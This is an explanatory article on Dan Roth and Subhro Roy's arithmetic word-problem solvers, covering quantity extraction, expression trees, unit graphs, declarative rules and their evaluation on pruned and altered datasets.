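# Dan Roth and Subhro Roy on quantitative reasoning and math word problems

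## Reading quantities from text, and the first solver

An arithmetic word problem is a short story with numbers and a question, which the reader answers by adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing some of those numbers. Between 2015 and 2018, the computer scientist Dan Roth and his doctoral student Subhro Roy built a series of programs that take such a problem in English and work out the calculation. They did most of this work at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign, where Roth ran a group in natural language processing, the part of computer science that deals with human language. Roy completed his doctorate there in 2017, went to MIT as a postdoctoral researcher and then joined Microsoft. Roth moved to the University of Pennsylvania, and his biography page there, *Dan Roth*, also lists him as Chief AI Scientist at Oracle.

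School word problems were a stand-in for the broader task of reasoning about quantities in everyday text. In *Solving General Arithmetic Word Problems* (2016, first released in 2015), Roy and Roth mention that the same kind of problem appears in financial news and election coverage. Roy makes the fullest case for this idea in his doctoral thesis, *Reasoning about Quantities in Natural Language* (2017). One of his examples is a Chicago Tribune sentence about a campaign that spent $13.6 million up to an election in February and an additional $6.3 million in the five weeks after it. To get the total of $19.9 million, a reader has to see that both figures are dollars, that the same campaign spent both, and that "additional" means the second sum is not part of the first. Another example is a report of bombings near a refugee camp on the Syrian border with Jordan. To count the dead, the reader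 has to add up victims from several sentences and leave out the 85,000 people who live in the camp.

Roy argued that most of the reasoning about numbers that ordinary text requires has the form of a school word problem. School problems are also practical to work with because their language is simple, a few concepts cover most cases, and textbooks and tutoring websites supply many of them. The argument is weaker for inexact figures, such as the "at least seven people" killed and "several" injured in the same bombing report, which school worksheets rarely contain. Roy tested the solvers on school problems, so it was reasonable to expect that they could be used on newspapers, but this had not been shown.

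### Two approaches from 2014

Programs for word problems go back to STUDENT, which Daniel Bobrow wrote in 1964. It used hand-written rules and accepted only a narrow kind of English, in which a writer had to repeat a phrase word for word to refer to the same unknown twice. *The Gap of Semantic Parsing*, a 2018 survey by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, dates the period of hand-written rules from about 1960 to 2010. In 2014 two groups published programs that learned from solved examples instead.

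Kushman, Artzi and colleagues (2014), in *Learning to Automatically Solve Algebra Word Problems*, used equation templates, which are equations with their numbers left blank. In one problem, an amusement park charges $1.50 for a child and $4 for an adult, and 278 people pay $792 in total. The equations are x + y = 278 and 1.5x + 4y = 792, which give 128 children and 150 adults. Removing the four numbers leaves a template that fits any problem with two prices, a head count and a total. The program collects templates from its training problems. For a new problem, it scores combinations of a template and a way of filling its blanks from the text, and returns the most probable answer. An average problem has about four million such combinations, so the program keeps only the most promising ones as it goes.

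Kushman and colleagues tested the program on 514 problems from the tutoring site Algebra.com using five-fold cross-validation, in which they split the problems into five parts and tested the program on each part after training it on the other four. It answered 68.7% correctly. The problems used only 28 equation templates because the researchers had dropped every problem whose template occurred fewer than six times. The program cannot write an equation whose form was absent from its training data. It was also more accurate on common templates, answering 86.1% of problems correctly when the template occurred more than 20 times and 50.8% when it occurred ten times or fewer.

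*Learning to Solve Arithmetic Word Problems with Verb Categorization* (Hosseini, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2014), which Nate Kushman also co-authored, describes ARIS, a program that uses verbs to track who has how many of what. ARIS sorts each verb into one of seven categories by its effect on these amounts. A verb may report an amount, raise or lower it, move things from one holder to another, or create or destroy them. In one problem, Liz has 9 black kittens and gives some to Joan. Joan now has 11, Liz has 5 left, and 3 have spots. "Gave" moves an unknown number x from Liz to Joan, so Liz has 9 − x. A later sentence says Liz has 5, so x is 4. ARIS ignores the number with spots. It needs no templates, but it handles only addition and subtraction, and the researchers had to label verbs by hand to train it.

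Hosseini and colleagues compared the two programs on 395 addition and subtraction problems from three sources. When they trained on two sources and tested on the third, ARIS solved 77.7% and the template solver 64.0%. When they pooled the sources and split the problems at random, the template solver did better, solving 81.8% to ARIS's 79.5%. It gained almost 18 points because the random split gave it training problems that looked more like the test problems. Accuracy figures in this field are therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers divided the data.

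### From a phrase to a value, a unit and a change

Both of these programs tried to produce equations directly. *Reasoning about Quantities in Natural Language*, a 2015 paper by Roy, Vieira and Roth, starts a step earlier, with the quantities in the text. Roy reused its title for the thesis. The paper represents each quantity, meaning a number together with what it counts or measures, as a triple of value, unit and change. The value is a number or a range, the unit is a noun phrase such as "US soldiers", and the change records whether the number describes a rise or fall, as in a stock that "increased 10 percent".

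The first step is to find each quantity phrase in the text. Classifiers, which are programs trained on labelled examples to choose one of a few labels, mark where each phrase begins and ends. For each word, they use clues such as its part of speech, whether it contains a digit, whether it appears on a list of units, months or written numbers, and the three words on either side. In tests on news sentences and similar text, they found 79.3% of the phrases with exactly the right boundaries.

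Hand-written rules then convert the phrase into the triple. Written numbers become digits, a mile becomes 1,609.344 metres, and "more than 500" becomes the range from 500 upwards. "Teenage" becomes 13 to 19 years. For approximate figures the rules allow 20% either way, so "about six and a half hours" becomes 5.2 to 7.8 hours. An "additional 10 books" becomes +10 books, where the plus sign marks a change.

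The unit is usually next to the number. When it isn't, the program infers it from the structure of the sentence. One of the paper's examples is a United Nations report in which the number of adults and children with HIV/AIDS "reached 39.4 million". No noun follows "39.4 million", so the program takes the unit from the subject of "reached", which it finds with a tool that identifies who did what in a sentence. If the subject is a pronoun, as in "it increased to 95", another tool first finds what "it" refers to. Both tools are slow, so the program runs them only when the phrase containing the number has no unit.

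### Quantity entailment

To test whether the triples were useful, Roy and colleagues defined a task called quantity entailment. The program receives a passage and a quantity from a second sentence, and determines whether the passage implies that quantity, contradicts it, or has no bearing on it. In their main example, the passage reports that a bomb in a university cafeteria killed five Americans and four Israelis, and the second sentence mentions nine people killed. A reader makes this inference immediately, but a program has to identify Americans and Israelis as people and determine that the two groups can be added.

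The program compares quantities in a fixed order:

1. If only one of the two describes a change, they are unrelated.
2. If their units are not comparable, they are also unrelated. To decide this the program looks for a synonym or a "kind of" link in WordNet, a large database of word meanings, which the researchers extended with lists of nationalities and jobs.
3. If the passage's unit is the more specific and its value falls inside the other value, the passage implies the quantity. "More than 50" implies "at least 10".
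4. In every remaining case the program reports a contradiction.

Before comparing, the program also derives some quantities that the passage leaves implicit, such as a length of time from its start and end. The paper lists addition, as in the bombing example, among the common patterns, but its three derivation rules for the program cover only ratios and ranges.

The test set consisted of 384 pairs of texts from earlier competitions on textual inference. A baseline that looked for an exact match of number and unit recovered 43.3% of the implied quantities, and the full system recovered 78.3%. When the researchers supplied the correct phrase boundaries by hand, the figure rose to 88.6%, so nearly half of the full system's misses came from the first step, finding the phrase. The tools for inferring missing units had added only about two points.

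The program was worse at finding contradictions than implied quantities, with an F1 score of 64.0 against 86.0. F1, the usual measure for such tasks, is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of the program's verdicts that are right, and recall, the share of the true cases that it finds. It equals 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so it is low if either figure is low. For contradictions, precision was 52.8% and recall was 81.1%. The fourth step above probably accounts for much of this. A passage about five people killed would "contradict" a sentence about twelve people injured, because both numbers count people and they differ, and the program ignores what happened to the people. Roy and colleagues give a similar case, in which ten students pass an exam and six fail. Asked whether at least eight failed, the program finds the ten students and answers yes. The researchers left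 such distinctions to whatever larger system might use theirs as a component.

One application, searching text for sums of money, needed less understanding of the text. The paper opens with the complaint that nobody can search the financial press for transactions of between one and two million pounds. On 100 paragraphs that mention sums of US dollars, the system found amounts within a given range with an F1 of 94.8, compared with 70.5 for plain text matching.

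### Three classifiers and the marbles problem

The same paper adds a word-problem solver that runs three classifiers in sequence. In the paper's example, Ryan has 72 marbles and 17 blocks and shares the marbles among 9 friends. The task is to find how many marbles each friend gets.

The program first extracts the three quantities. The pair classifier then considers the possible pairs, (72, 17), (17, 9) and (9, 72), and gives each a score

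score(p) = w · φ(Q, p),

where Q is the text of the problem and p is a pair. The function φ turns the two into a list of features, mostly yes-or-no facts about the wording and the units, and w holds a weight for each feature. The pair with the highest score wins. One feature records whether a quantity's unit appears in the last sentence of the problem. Marbles and friends do, and blocks do not, which favours 72 and 9. The 17 is an irrelevant quantity, a number in the story that the solution does not use.

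The operation classifier scores addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in the same way, given the text and the chosen pair. Here "shares" and "each" are the natural evidence for division. The order classifier runs last, and only for subtraction and division, because the order of the numbers changes the result. It should choose 72 ÷ 9 rather than 9 ÷ 72, giving the answer 8.

Each classifier learns its weights from problems with the correct choice marked, adjusting them when it chooses wrongly. Roy and colleagues collected 1,404 problems from two worksheet websites, 445 of them with three numbers and the rest with two. The four operations were fairly evenly represented, and always guessing division would have given the right operation only 28% of the time. Under two-fold cross-validation, with half the problems for training and half for testing in turn, the accuracies were as follows.

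| Component | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Pair of numbers (three-number problems only) | 94.3% |
| Operation | 91.8% |
| Order (subtraction and division only) | 95.9% |
| Correct final answer | 86.9% |

The final figure is lower than the others because a mistake by any one classifier makes the answer wrong. A division problem with three numbers needs all three choices to be right, which would happen about 83% of the time if the errors were independent (0.943 × 0.918 × 0.959). Later classifiers cannot correct an earlier choice, even if it scored only slightly higher than the alternative. Roy and colleagues suggested passing each classifier's uncertainty to the next as a possible improvement.

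The solver was designed only for problems with two or three numbers, and it applied one operation to two of them, so it could not solve problems that needed several steps. The researchers also removed some problems by hand. One asked how many books a boy reads in 3 weeks at 2 books a day, which requires knowing that a week has seven days. Another asked how many baskets are needed for 10 apples if each basket holds 9, which requires the common sense to round a fraction up. Among the remaining problems, the solver had trouble with unusual questions, such as one that asked who had more sweets and how many more.

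A more serious doubt is that the solver may have scored well by recognising sentences that closely matched its training data. The classifiers' features were largely single words and pairs of neighbouring words from the sentences containing numbers. Worksheet sites tend to print the same exercise repeatedly with new names and figures, so copies of one exercise could appear in both the training and test halves.

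Roy and Roth tested this when they built their next solver. They replaced the nouns and numbers in each problem with grammatical tags, grouped together problems whose remaining wording was more than 90% alike, and kept at most five from each group. They also kept each group entirely in either the training set or the test set. That left 562 problems, about two in five of the original collection. The three-classifier solver answered 52.7% of these correctly under five-fold cross-validation. Roy and Roth attributed this to its dependence on particular words and on the words around each number. Some of the fall from 86.9% may be due to the smaller training set, which had about 450 problems instead of about 700. But a drop of 34 points is hard to attribute to that alone, and it resembles what happened to the template solver a year earlier, when it was tested on problems from a source it had not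 trained on.

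## Building the calculation as an expression tree

The three-classifier solver could apply only one operation to two numbers. Many school problems need more steps, including the one that opens Roy and Roth's next paper. In that problem, Gwen keeps 9 books on each shelf. She has 2 types of books, with 3 shelves of mystery books and 5 of picture books. To find the total, a reader calculates (3 + 5) × 9 = 72 and ignores the 2.

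Roy and Roth presented a program for such problems, the tree solver, at a conference in Lisbon in September 2015. They trained a classifier to predict the operation that links two numbers, applied it to every pair in the problem, and assembled the results into one calculation. They chose this approach because they doubted that a program could predict a whole calculation directly from the text, and they did not want to depend on equation templates, which work only if a training problem had the same equation. Their method works only if each pair of numbers in a calculation has a single correct operation.

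### Expression trees and their standard form

An expression tree is a calculation drawn as a tree, with numbers at the leaves and operations at the branching points. The tree for Gwen's books has a multiplication at the top, with 9 on one side and the addition of 3 and 5 on the other. The operation that links two numbers is the one where the branches leading up from them first meet. The branches from 3 and 5 meet at the addition, and the branch from 9 meets each of them at the multiplication.

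The difficulty is that one calculation can have several trees. Roy and Roth's example is (3 × 5) + 7 − 8 − 9, which equals 5. Extra brackets show two ways of drawing it:

- In (3 × 5) + (7 − (8 + 9)), the numbers 5 and 8 meet at an addition.
- In ((3 × 5) + 7) − (8 + 9), they meet at a subtraction.

Both trees give the right answer, but they would teach a classifier different labels for the same pair. Roy and Roth therefore defined a standard form, the monotonic expression tree. It has to meet four conditions, in which two operations are connected if one is directly above the other:

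1. If an addition and a subtraction are connected, the subtraction is on top.
2. If a multiplication and a division are connected, the division is on top.
3. No two subtractions are connected.
4. No two divisions are connected.

The tree with the subtraction at the top meets all four conditions. The other tree breaks condition 1, because it has an addition directly above a subtraction. A tree that works from left to right, as in (((3 × 5) + 7) − 8) − 9, breaks condition 3.

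### Why every pair has one operation

Roy and Roth prove that every calculation that uses each number at most once has a monotonic tree, and that all monotonic trees for the same calculation give the same operation for every pair of numbers.

Roy and Roth show that a monotonic tree always exists by giving a recipe for building one. The recipe starts with a group of connected additions and subtractions and the terms they combine, which in the example are 3 × 5, 7, 8 and 9. It adds up the terms with a plus sign, separately adds up those with a minus sign, and puts a single subtraction above the two sums. It treats multiplication and division the same way.

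The proof that the trees agree starts with small calculations and works up to longer ones. A calculation with two numbers has only one monotonic tree. For a longer calculation, Roy and Roth argue that the group of connected operations at the top must be of the same kind, with the same terms, in any two trees. Turning a sum into a product would require taking out a common factor, and so using a number twice, like the 9 on the left side of 3 × 9 + 5 × 9 = (3 + 5) × 9. Two numbers from different terms therefore meet in the top group, where the standard form fixes their operation, while two numbers from the same term meet inside that term, which is a shorter calculation that the proof has already covered.

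This argument doesn't account for changes of sign. For any four numbers, a − b × (c − d) equals a + b × (d − c). Both versions use each number once and have monotonic trees, but a and b meet at a subtraction in one and at an addition in the other. The theorem holds if "the same calculation" allows only reordering and regrouping. The gap matters little for school problems. Unless c and d are equal, one of the two versions produces a negative number along the way, and a child counting books has no reason to use negative numbers.

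The condition that each number appears only once limits the solver more in practice. It does no harm in Gwen's problem, because (3 + 5) × 9 uses each number once and gives the same 72 as 3 × 9 + 5 × 9. But the solver cannot handle problems that can only be solved by using a number twice, or that need a number missing from the text, such as the seven days in a week.

### What the solver extracts for each quantity

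In place of most of the earlier solver's single-word clues, the tree solver uses five pieces of information about each quantity, which Roy and Roth call a quantity schema:

- **Verb.** The program starts at the number and moves up through the grammatical structure of the sentence to the first verb.
- **Subject.** This is the noun phrase that is the subject of that verb.
- **Unit.** The unit consists of the other words in the number's phrase, plus any "of" phrase that follows. If there are none, the program borrows the unit of a neighbouring quantity.
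- **Related nouns.** These are noun phrases attached to the quantity by a preposition, such as "a pile" in "8 apples in a pile".
- **Rate.** A rate is a quantity of the form "A per B". The program records whether the quantity is a rate and what A and B are. "Each egg costs 2 dollars" gives dollars per egg.

The program was meant to leave out details that don't affect the answer. In one problem, Tom had $74 last week, washed cars over the weekend and now has $86, and the question is how much he made. The calculation would be the same however he earned the money. The program also shortens the question, keeping only the part before "if" in "How much will John have to pay if he wants to buy 7 oranges?"

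Two classifiers use this information. The relevance classifier scores how likely each quantity is to be irrelevant, mainly by comparing its unit with the words of the question. Sometimes it also needs the related nouns. In another example from the paper, there are 8 apples in a pile, each apple comes in a package of 11, and someone adds 5 apples to the pile. The question is how many apples are in the pile. One reason to leave out the 11 is that the sentence about packages doesn't mention the pile.

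The operation classifier scores six labels for a pair of quantities. Roy's thesis lists them as addition, multiplication, and two each for subtraction and division, one for each order of the numbers. The classifier therefore also determines the order, which the earlier solver left to a separate classifier. Its evidence includes the verbs, whether the units match, which number is larger, and whether one quantity is a rate with either of its two units matching the other quantity's unit. It still uses some nearby words, but only adverbs and comparatives such as "more".

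This evidence fits the operations in Gwen's problem well. The 9 is a rate, books per shelf, and both 3 and 5 count shelves, so each should multiply the 9. Since 3 and 5 count the same kind of thing, it is natural to add them. The 2 is harder to classify. Under the program's rule for "of" phrases, the unit of "2 types of books" includes the word "books", which also appears in the question, so comparing units would make the 2 look relevant.

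### Scoring a whole calculation

The program combines the two classifiers' scores to rate each candidate calculation E:

Score(E) = w × (sum of IRR(q) over the numbers that E leaves out) + (sum of PAIR(p, q, op) over the pairs of numbers that E uses)

IRR(q) is the relevance classifier's score for q being irrelevant. PAIR(p, q, op) is the operation classifier's score for the operation that links p and q in E's monotonic tree. The weight w balances the two sums, and Roy and Roth chose it from seven values between a millionth and a million by accuracy on the training data. For the correct solution to Gwen's problem, the score is

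w × IRR(2) + PAIR(3, 5, +) + PAIR(3, 9, ×) + PAIR(5, 9, ×).

A calculation with three numbers has only two operations, but this formula uses scores for three pairs. With five numbers, there are four operations and ten pairs. The extra scores can correct mistakes. Suppose the classifier scores division slightly above multiplication for 3 and 9 but is right about the other two pairs. Its preferred labels are then addition, division and multiplication, and no tree fits all three. In any tree with three numbers, the top operation links one number to both of the others, so two pairs must share an operation. The program therefore has to change at least one label, and the correct tree only requires replacing division with multiplication, which scored almost as high. But if the classifier had wrongly preferred addition for 3 and 9, its labels would have fitted 3 + 5 × 9 = 48, and the program could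 not have detected the mistake.

To help exclude wrong calculations, the program also rejects negative answers and, for questions such as "how many", answers that are not whole numbers. The whole-number rule eliminates (3 + 5) ÷ 9 as an answer to Gwen's problem, for example.

This is an example of constrained inference, which considers only the combinations of several classifiers' outputs that obey stated rules and chooses the one that scores best. Roth had worked on it for more than a decade. Roth and Yih, in *A Linear Programming Formulation for Global Inference in Natural Language Tasks* (2004), applied it to finding names in news text and the relations between them. In their made-up example sentence, J. V. Oswald is murdered at JFK by an assassin called R. U. KFJ. One classifier labels the names as people, places or organisations, and another labels relations such as "kill". Used separately,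 they might label a name as a place and also as the victim of a killing. Roth and Yih's program picks the best-scoring set of labels in which killer and victim are both people. Chang, Ratinov and Roth (2012), in *Structured learning with constrained conditional models*, later developed the idea into a general framework. Because the classifiers are trained without the rules, researchers can add or remove a rule without retraining them.

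There are too many possible calculations to score them all, so the tree solver uses a beam search. It starts with every subset of two or more of the problem's numbers, which gives 11 subsets for Gwen's four numbers. It then joins two terms at a time, for example turning 9, 3 and 5 into 9 and (3 + 5), and then into (3 + 5) × 9. After each step it keeps only the 200 highest-scoring partial calculations, so it can occasionally discard one that would have led to the highest-scoring result. It returns the highest-scoring complete calculation that obeys the rules, or the highest-scoring one overall if none does.

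### Results on three datasets

Roy and Roth tested the solver on three sets of problems. The first was Hosseini and colleagues' set of 395 addition and subtraction problems, for which they kept the split by source. The second was the pruned collection of 562 one-step problems, on which they used five-fold cross-validation. The third was a new set of 600 multi-step problems, 100 for each of six combinations of operations. They tested the solver on each combination after training it on the other five.

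| Solver | Addition and subtraction | One-step | Multi-step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree solver, both rules | 72.0% | 73.9% | 45.2% |
| Tree solver, positive answers only | 78.0% | 72.5% | 36.5% |
| Tree solver, whole numbers only | 71.8% | 73.4% | 39.0% |
| Tree solver, no rules | 77.7% | 71.9% | 29.6% |
| ARIS | 77.7% | not tested | not tested |
| Three-classifier solver | not tested | 52.7% | not tested |
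| Template solver | 64.0% | 73.7% | 2.3% |

On the addition and subtraction problems, Roy and Roth reported a new record of 78.0%, against 77.7% for ARIS, a difference of about one problem. They had to switch off the whole-number rule to reach it. With both rules on, the tree solver was almost six points behind ARIS. Roy and Roth note only that the rule is useful mainly for division, which this set does not contain. The rule probably hurt accuracy because some of the problems involve prices or rainfall, where the right answer can be a decimal. The tree solver did have the advantage of not needing hand-labeled verbs for training.

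On the one-step problems, the expression-tree solver beat the three-classifier solver by 21 points, which Roy and Roth credit to using quantity schemas instead of nearby words. But the template solver came within about one problem of the expression-tree solver's score. Roy and Roth explain that single-operation problems need very few equation templates, so the right one has usually appeared in the training data. Pruning had removed repeated wording from the dataset, but the problems still used the same few calculations.

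The multi-step test removed most of that repetition as well, which is why the template solver scored only 2.3%. The tree solver's 45.2% is therefore the better evidence that learning about pairs carries over to new kinds of problem. The test was slightly easier than Roy and Roth describe, though. They write that the solver was never trained on problems with the same set of operations as the test problems, but two of the six types, "addition followed by subtraction" and "subtraction followed by addition", use the same set. In standard form, a + b − c and a − b + c have trees of the same shape, so for a third of the problems the training data could include very similar calculations.

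The operation classifier labelled 60.0% of the pairs in the multi-step set correctly, but it labelled every pair correctly in only 25.8% of the problems. Without the two rules, the solver still answered 29.6% of the problems correctly, so combining the labels into a tree must have corrected some of the classifier's mistakes. Most of the improvement came from the rules, which added almost 16 points. They check only the sign of the answer and whether it is a whole number. This helps because people who write worksheets usually choose numbers that work out neatly, but the rules would be less reliable for a newspaper report about a company's change in profit.

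None of the three datasets contained problems quite like Gwen's. The multi-step set had no irrelevant quantities, so Roy and Roth switched off the relevance classifier for it. The other two had irrelevant quantities, but one had only single-step problems and the other had no multiplication or division. Roy and Roth write that their solver could solve Gwen's problem, but the experiments do not show how often it would solve other problems that combine the same difficulties.

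Later comparisons are hard to interpret. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues give the tree solver 45.2% on the multi-step set and list three other tree-building programs with higher scores: Roy and Roth's own next solver (2017), with 53.5%, ALGES (2015), with 65.0%, and MathDQN (2018), with 75.5%. ALGES searches all valid trees, which takes dozens of times as much computation. Zhang and colleagues state that all these scores come from three-fold cross-validation, but the tree solver's score is identical to the one Roy and Roth got when they split the problems by type. If the other programs trained on a mixture of all six types, they had an easier test. Zhang and colleagues also report that the tree solver answered only 26.1% of a larger and more varied set of 7,070 problems, nearly all of them multi-step, while the best program they list for that set reached 39.1%.

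Zaporojets, Bekoulis and colleagues (2020), in *Solving Arithmetic Word Problems by Scoring Equations with Recursive Neural Networks*, say the monotonic tree greatly reduces the number of calculations to search. They object that the method needs many hand-designed features, which are difficult to extend to operations on more than two numbers. Their program uses a neural network to score the whole tree at once. On a different set of 508 problems, it beat the previous best result by 3 points overall and by more than 15 on the more complex problems.

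Roy and Roth traced 39% of the operation classifier's mistakes on one-step problems to faulty quantity schemas, which the tree solver builds before it scores any pair. In "How many 4-dollar toys can he buy?", for instance, the program failed to recognise the 4 as a rate, in dollars per toy.

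## Adding units and rules, and testing on altered problems

If the tree solver misread a quantity's unit, it could not correct the mistake later. Roy and Roth (2017) made units part of the prediction in *Unit Dependency Graph and its Application to Arithmetic Word Problem Solving*. Their next program, the unit solver, chooses a calculation together with a description of how the units are related, and accepts only combinations that agree.

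### The unit dependency graph

In the paper's main example, Isabel picks 66 flowers to make bouquets of 8. Ten wilt, and the question is how many bouquets she can still make. The answer is (66 − 10) ÷ 8 = 7.

A unit dependency graph has one point for each number and one for the question. It marks which of these are rates, and lines between the points show which units match. The graph for Isabel's problem contains the following information:

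- The 66 and the 10 have the same unit, flowers.
- The 8 is a rate, flowers per bouquet.
- The "flowers" in this rate match the unit of 66 and 10.
- The "bouquets" in this rate match the unit of the question.

No line joins the question to 66 or 10, because bouquets and flowers are different units.

The graph rules out several wrong calculations. One is 66 − 10 − 8 = 48, which subtracts a rate from a plain count. If a number is a rate and the question doesn't ask for one, the solver requires at least one multiplication or division between that number and the top of the expression tree. The graph also rules out (66 − 10) × 8 = 448, because multiplying by "flowers per bouquet" makes sense only if the other number counts bouquets, and in the graph 66 and 10 count flowers.

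The solver predicts this graph from the text. One classifier determines whether each number is a rate and whether the question asks for one. Another chooses one of six labels for each pair, such as "same unit" or "no relation". On the main test set, the first was right 96.7% of the time and the second 87.1%. Constrained inference then assembled a completely correct graph for 73.6% of the problems.

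The solver chooses an answer by adding the graph's score to the tree solver's score for the calculation, with weights to balance them, so it can recover from a misread unit if the rest of the evidence is strong enough. The calculation (66 − 10) × 8 is still possible, but it requires a graph that treats the flowers as bouquets, which should score badly.

Training required little extra labelling. Annotators marked the rates in only 300 problems, because the solutions to the others contained no multiplication or division and so involved no rates. A short algorithm then worked out most of the lines from the correct expression trees.

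### Testing with less repetition

Roy and Roth had tested the tree solver separately on different types of problem, so it never had to tell all the types apart. For the unit solver, they pooled three collections. In some of these, irrelevant quantities were written as words and relevant ones as digits, which gave away the numbers to ignore, so they converted all the quantities to digits. They also removed near-duplicates until no two problems shared more than 80% of their words and word pairs, which left 831 problems. From these they made two overlapping subsets of 415 problems, one with little reuse of words and one with little reuse of equation templates.

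The table gives the accuracies under five-fold cross-validation.

| Solver | All 831 problems | Low reuse of words | Low reuse of equation templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template solver | 73.7% | 65.5% | 71.3% |
| Tree solver | 79.4% | 63.6% | 74.7% |
| Unit solver | 81.7% | 68.9% | 79.5% |

ALGES, which had scored higher than the tree solver on multi-step problems, reached only 60.4% on the full set because it cannot leave out irrelevant quantities.

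Roy and Roth had removed the whole-number rule from the tree solver used in this comparison and given the solver more information about the words near each number. In 2015 they had credited its success to relying less on such words, so this change may explain why it lost almost 16 points on the subset with low reuse of words, where it fell behind even the template solver. The smaller training set is unlikely to be the main cause, since the other subset was the same size and the tree solver lost less than 5 points there.

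The unit solver used the same extra word information and lost almost 13 points when words were less repetitive. But it led the tree solver by about 5 points on both subsets, more than on the full set. Most of the gain came from problems in which the tree solver's calculation made no sense for the units. In one, a debate team of 26 boys and 46 girls splits into groups of 9. The tree solver multiplied 72 by 9 to get the number of groups, while the unit solver divided 72 by 9.

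About half of the unit solver's remaining mistakes involved irrelevant quantities. Another 23% came from a lack of mathematical understanding, for example on questions about how many more of something a person has.

### Four concepts and 31 rules

Units often rule out some operations but leave more than one possible. Isabel's 66 and 10 both count flowers, so the units allow either addition or subtraction, and only the word "wilted" shows which to use. In *Mapping to Declarative Knowledge for Word Problem Solving* (2018), Roy and Roth added this kind of knowledge through declarative rules, which are hand-written statements of which operation follows when certain facts about two quantities hold. Their program, the rule solver, has 31 rules grouped under four concepts.

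| Concept | Number of rules | Example | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer | 18 | Stephen owns 5 books. Daniel gave him 4 books. | 5 + 4 |
| Units | 3 | Stephen has 5 bags. Each bag has 4 apples. | 5 × 4 |
| Explicit comparison | 7 | Stephen has 5 apples. Daniel has 4 more apples than Stephen. | 5 + 4 |
| Part and whole | 3 | Mrs. Hilt has 5 pecan pies and 4 apple pies. | 5 + 4 |

The transfer rules group verbs into five classes (having, getting, giving, constructing and destroying) that largely follow the verb categories in ARIS. Nine rules apply when both quantities have the same subject. If Stephen has 5 books and gives away 4, "have" followed by "give" means subtraction. The other nine apply when the subject of one verb is the recipient of the other, and they swap addition and subtraction. If Stephen has 5 books and Daniel gives him 4, the same pair of verbs means addition.

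One of the paper's worked examples uses both kinds of transfer rule. Tim's cat had 6 kittens. He gave 3 to Jessica, and then Sara gave him 9. The question is how many he has now. The solver proceeds as follows:

1. It compares 6 and 9. The verbs are "had" and "gave", and the owner of the 6 is the recipient of the 9. The rule gives addition, so the result is 6 + 9 = 15.
2. It combines this sum with 3. The rules only compare two numbers, so the solver lets 6 stand for the sum. The verbs are again "had" and "gave", but now the owner of the 6 is the giver of the 3. The rule gives subtraction, and 15 − 3 = 12.

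"Gave" therefore leads to addition once and subtraction once, depending on who gives to whom. To work out who is who, the solver must match "Tim's cat", the grammatical subject of "had", with "he" and "him". It uses a basic method, looking mainly at how many words two phrases share and whether one of them is a pronoun.

### Learning which rule applies

The rules are fixed, but the solver learns when to use them. It scores a calculation by adding two scores for each operation, one for the choice of concept and one for the choice of rule within that concept. The training data contain the correct calculation for each problem and mark which numbers are rates, but they don't label the rules.

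Simple tests assign the concept labels. A phrase such as "more than" near either number indicates explicit comparison, and a multiplication or division involving a rate indicates units. For addition and subtraction, two identical verbs indicate part and whole, and different verbs indicate a transfer. When Roy and Roth checked a small sample, fewer than 5% of the labels were wrong.

To learn the choice of rule, the solver works backwards from the correct operation. If the solution adds 6 and 9 and the concept is transfer, any transfer rule that gives addition counts as right. Training reduces the following quantity for each operation:

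loss = (highest score of any rule in the concept, after adding 1 to each rule that gives the wrong operation) − (highest score of a rule that gives the right operation)

The loss is zero once a rule with the right operation scores at least 1 higher than every rule with the wrong one. In the process, the solver learns which clues suggest that two phrases refer to the same person. It then keeps the rule weights fixed while learning to choose concepts. Roy and Roth tried learning both together but got poor results.

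Some parts of the solver involve no learning. It starts with a list of about ten verbs for each class and puts a new verb in the class of the most similar listed verb, using a standard measure of word similarity. It also recognises comparison phrases from a list and uses unit-based rules to leave out irrelevant quantities.

### The trouble with "give"

The added knowledge did not improve the score on the pooled set. The rule solver answered 77.9% of the 831 problems correctly, compared with 79.7% for the unit solver and 78.3% for the tree solver. (The older solvers' scores differ from the 2017 figures because the researchers had since corrected some ungrammatical sentences.)

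Roy and Roth then examined the problems and found that "give" occurred only with subtraction. This is a surface pattern, meaning wording that predicts the answer in a dataset but isn't the reason for it. A solver could learn to subtract whenever a problem contained "give", and cross-validation would not expose the mistake because the test problems had the same pattern.

Removing near-duplicates does not solve this problem and can hide it. Two word problems that differ only in who gives to whom look like duplicates, but such pairs show whether a solver understands giving. *Semantic-based Data Augmentation for Math Word Problems* (2022) reports that a larger collection, built for low overlap, also contains very few similar questions with different equations.

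Roy and Roth therefore made altered problems, which are copies of test problems with a small change, to see whether a solver responds correctly. They took the correct calculation for each of the 831 problems and changed one operation, swapping addition with subtraction or multiplication with division. For example, they changed (10 − 2) ÷ 4 to (10 + 2) ÷ 4 and to (10 − 2) × 4. They kept only calculations with results greater than 1.

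Crowd workers saw the original problem with the new calculation and rewrote the text as little as possible to make the calculation correct. They had to keep all the numbers. The researchers discarded rewrites that did not fit the calculation or changed too much, which left 661 altered problems.

The paper credits two earlier studies that altered questions to test programs. In one, *Question Answering via Integer Programming over Semi-Structured Knowledge* (2016), Khashabi, Khot and colleagues, including Roth, replaced the wrong options in multiple-choice school science questions with common words from web searches. For example, a question about the month with the longest daylight offered "eastern", "June", "history" and "years". This made most questions easier for people, but the scores of the three programs tested fell by 10.5 to 24.4 points.

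In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) added a misleading sentence to Wikipedia paragraphs, and the average F1 score of sixteen programs fell from 75.4 to 36.4. They attributed this to "overstability", a failure to notice when a small difference in wording changes the meaning. Both earlier tests left the correct answer unchanged, but Roy and Roth's alterations change the correct calculation, so a solver that overlooks them gets the problem wrong.

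### Results on the altered problems

Roy and Roth trained all four solvers on the old set and tested them on the altered problems. They also ran five-fold cross-validation on the two sets combined, which had 1,492 problems in all.

| Solver | Old set, cross-validation | Trained on old set, tested on altered problems | Combined set, cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template solver | 72.0% | 24.2% | 54.6% |
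| Tree solver | 78.3% | 43.6% | 65.2% |
| Unit solver | 79.7% | 46.3% | 69.9% |
| Rule solver | 77.9% | 65.7% | 73.3% |

The template solver lost almost 48 points on the altered problems, the tree solver 35, the unit solver 33 and the rule solver 12. In one pair of problems from the paper, Adam has 70 marbles and gives 27 to Sam. All four solvers correctly found that Adam has 43 left. When Sam gives the 27 marbles to Adam instead, the answer is 97, and only the rule solver got it right.

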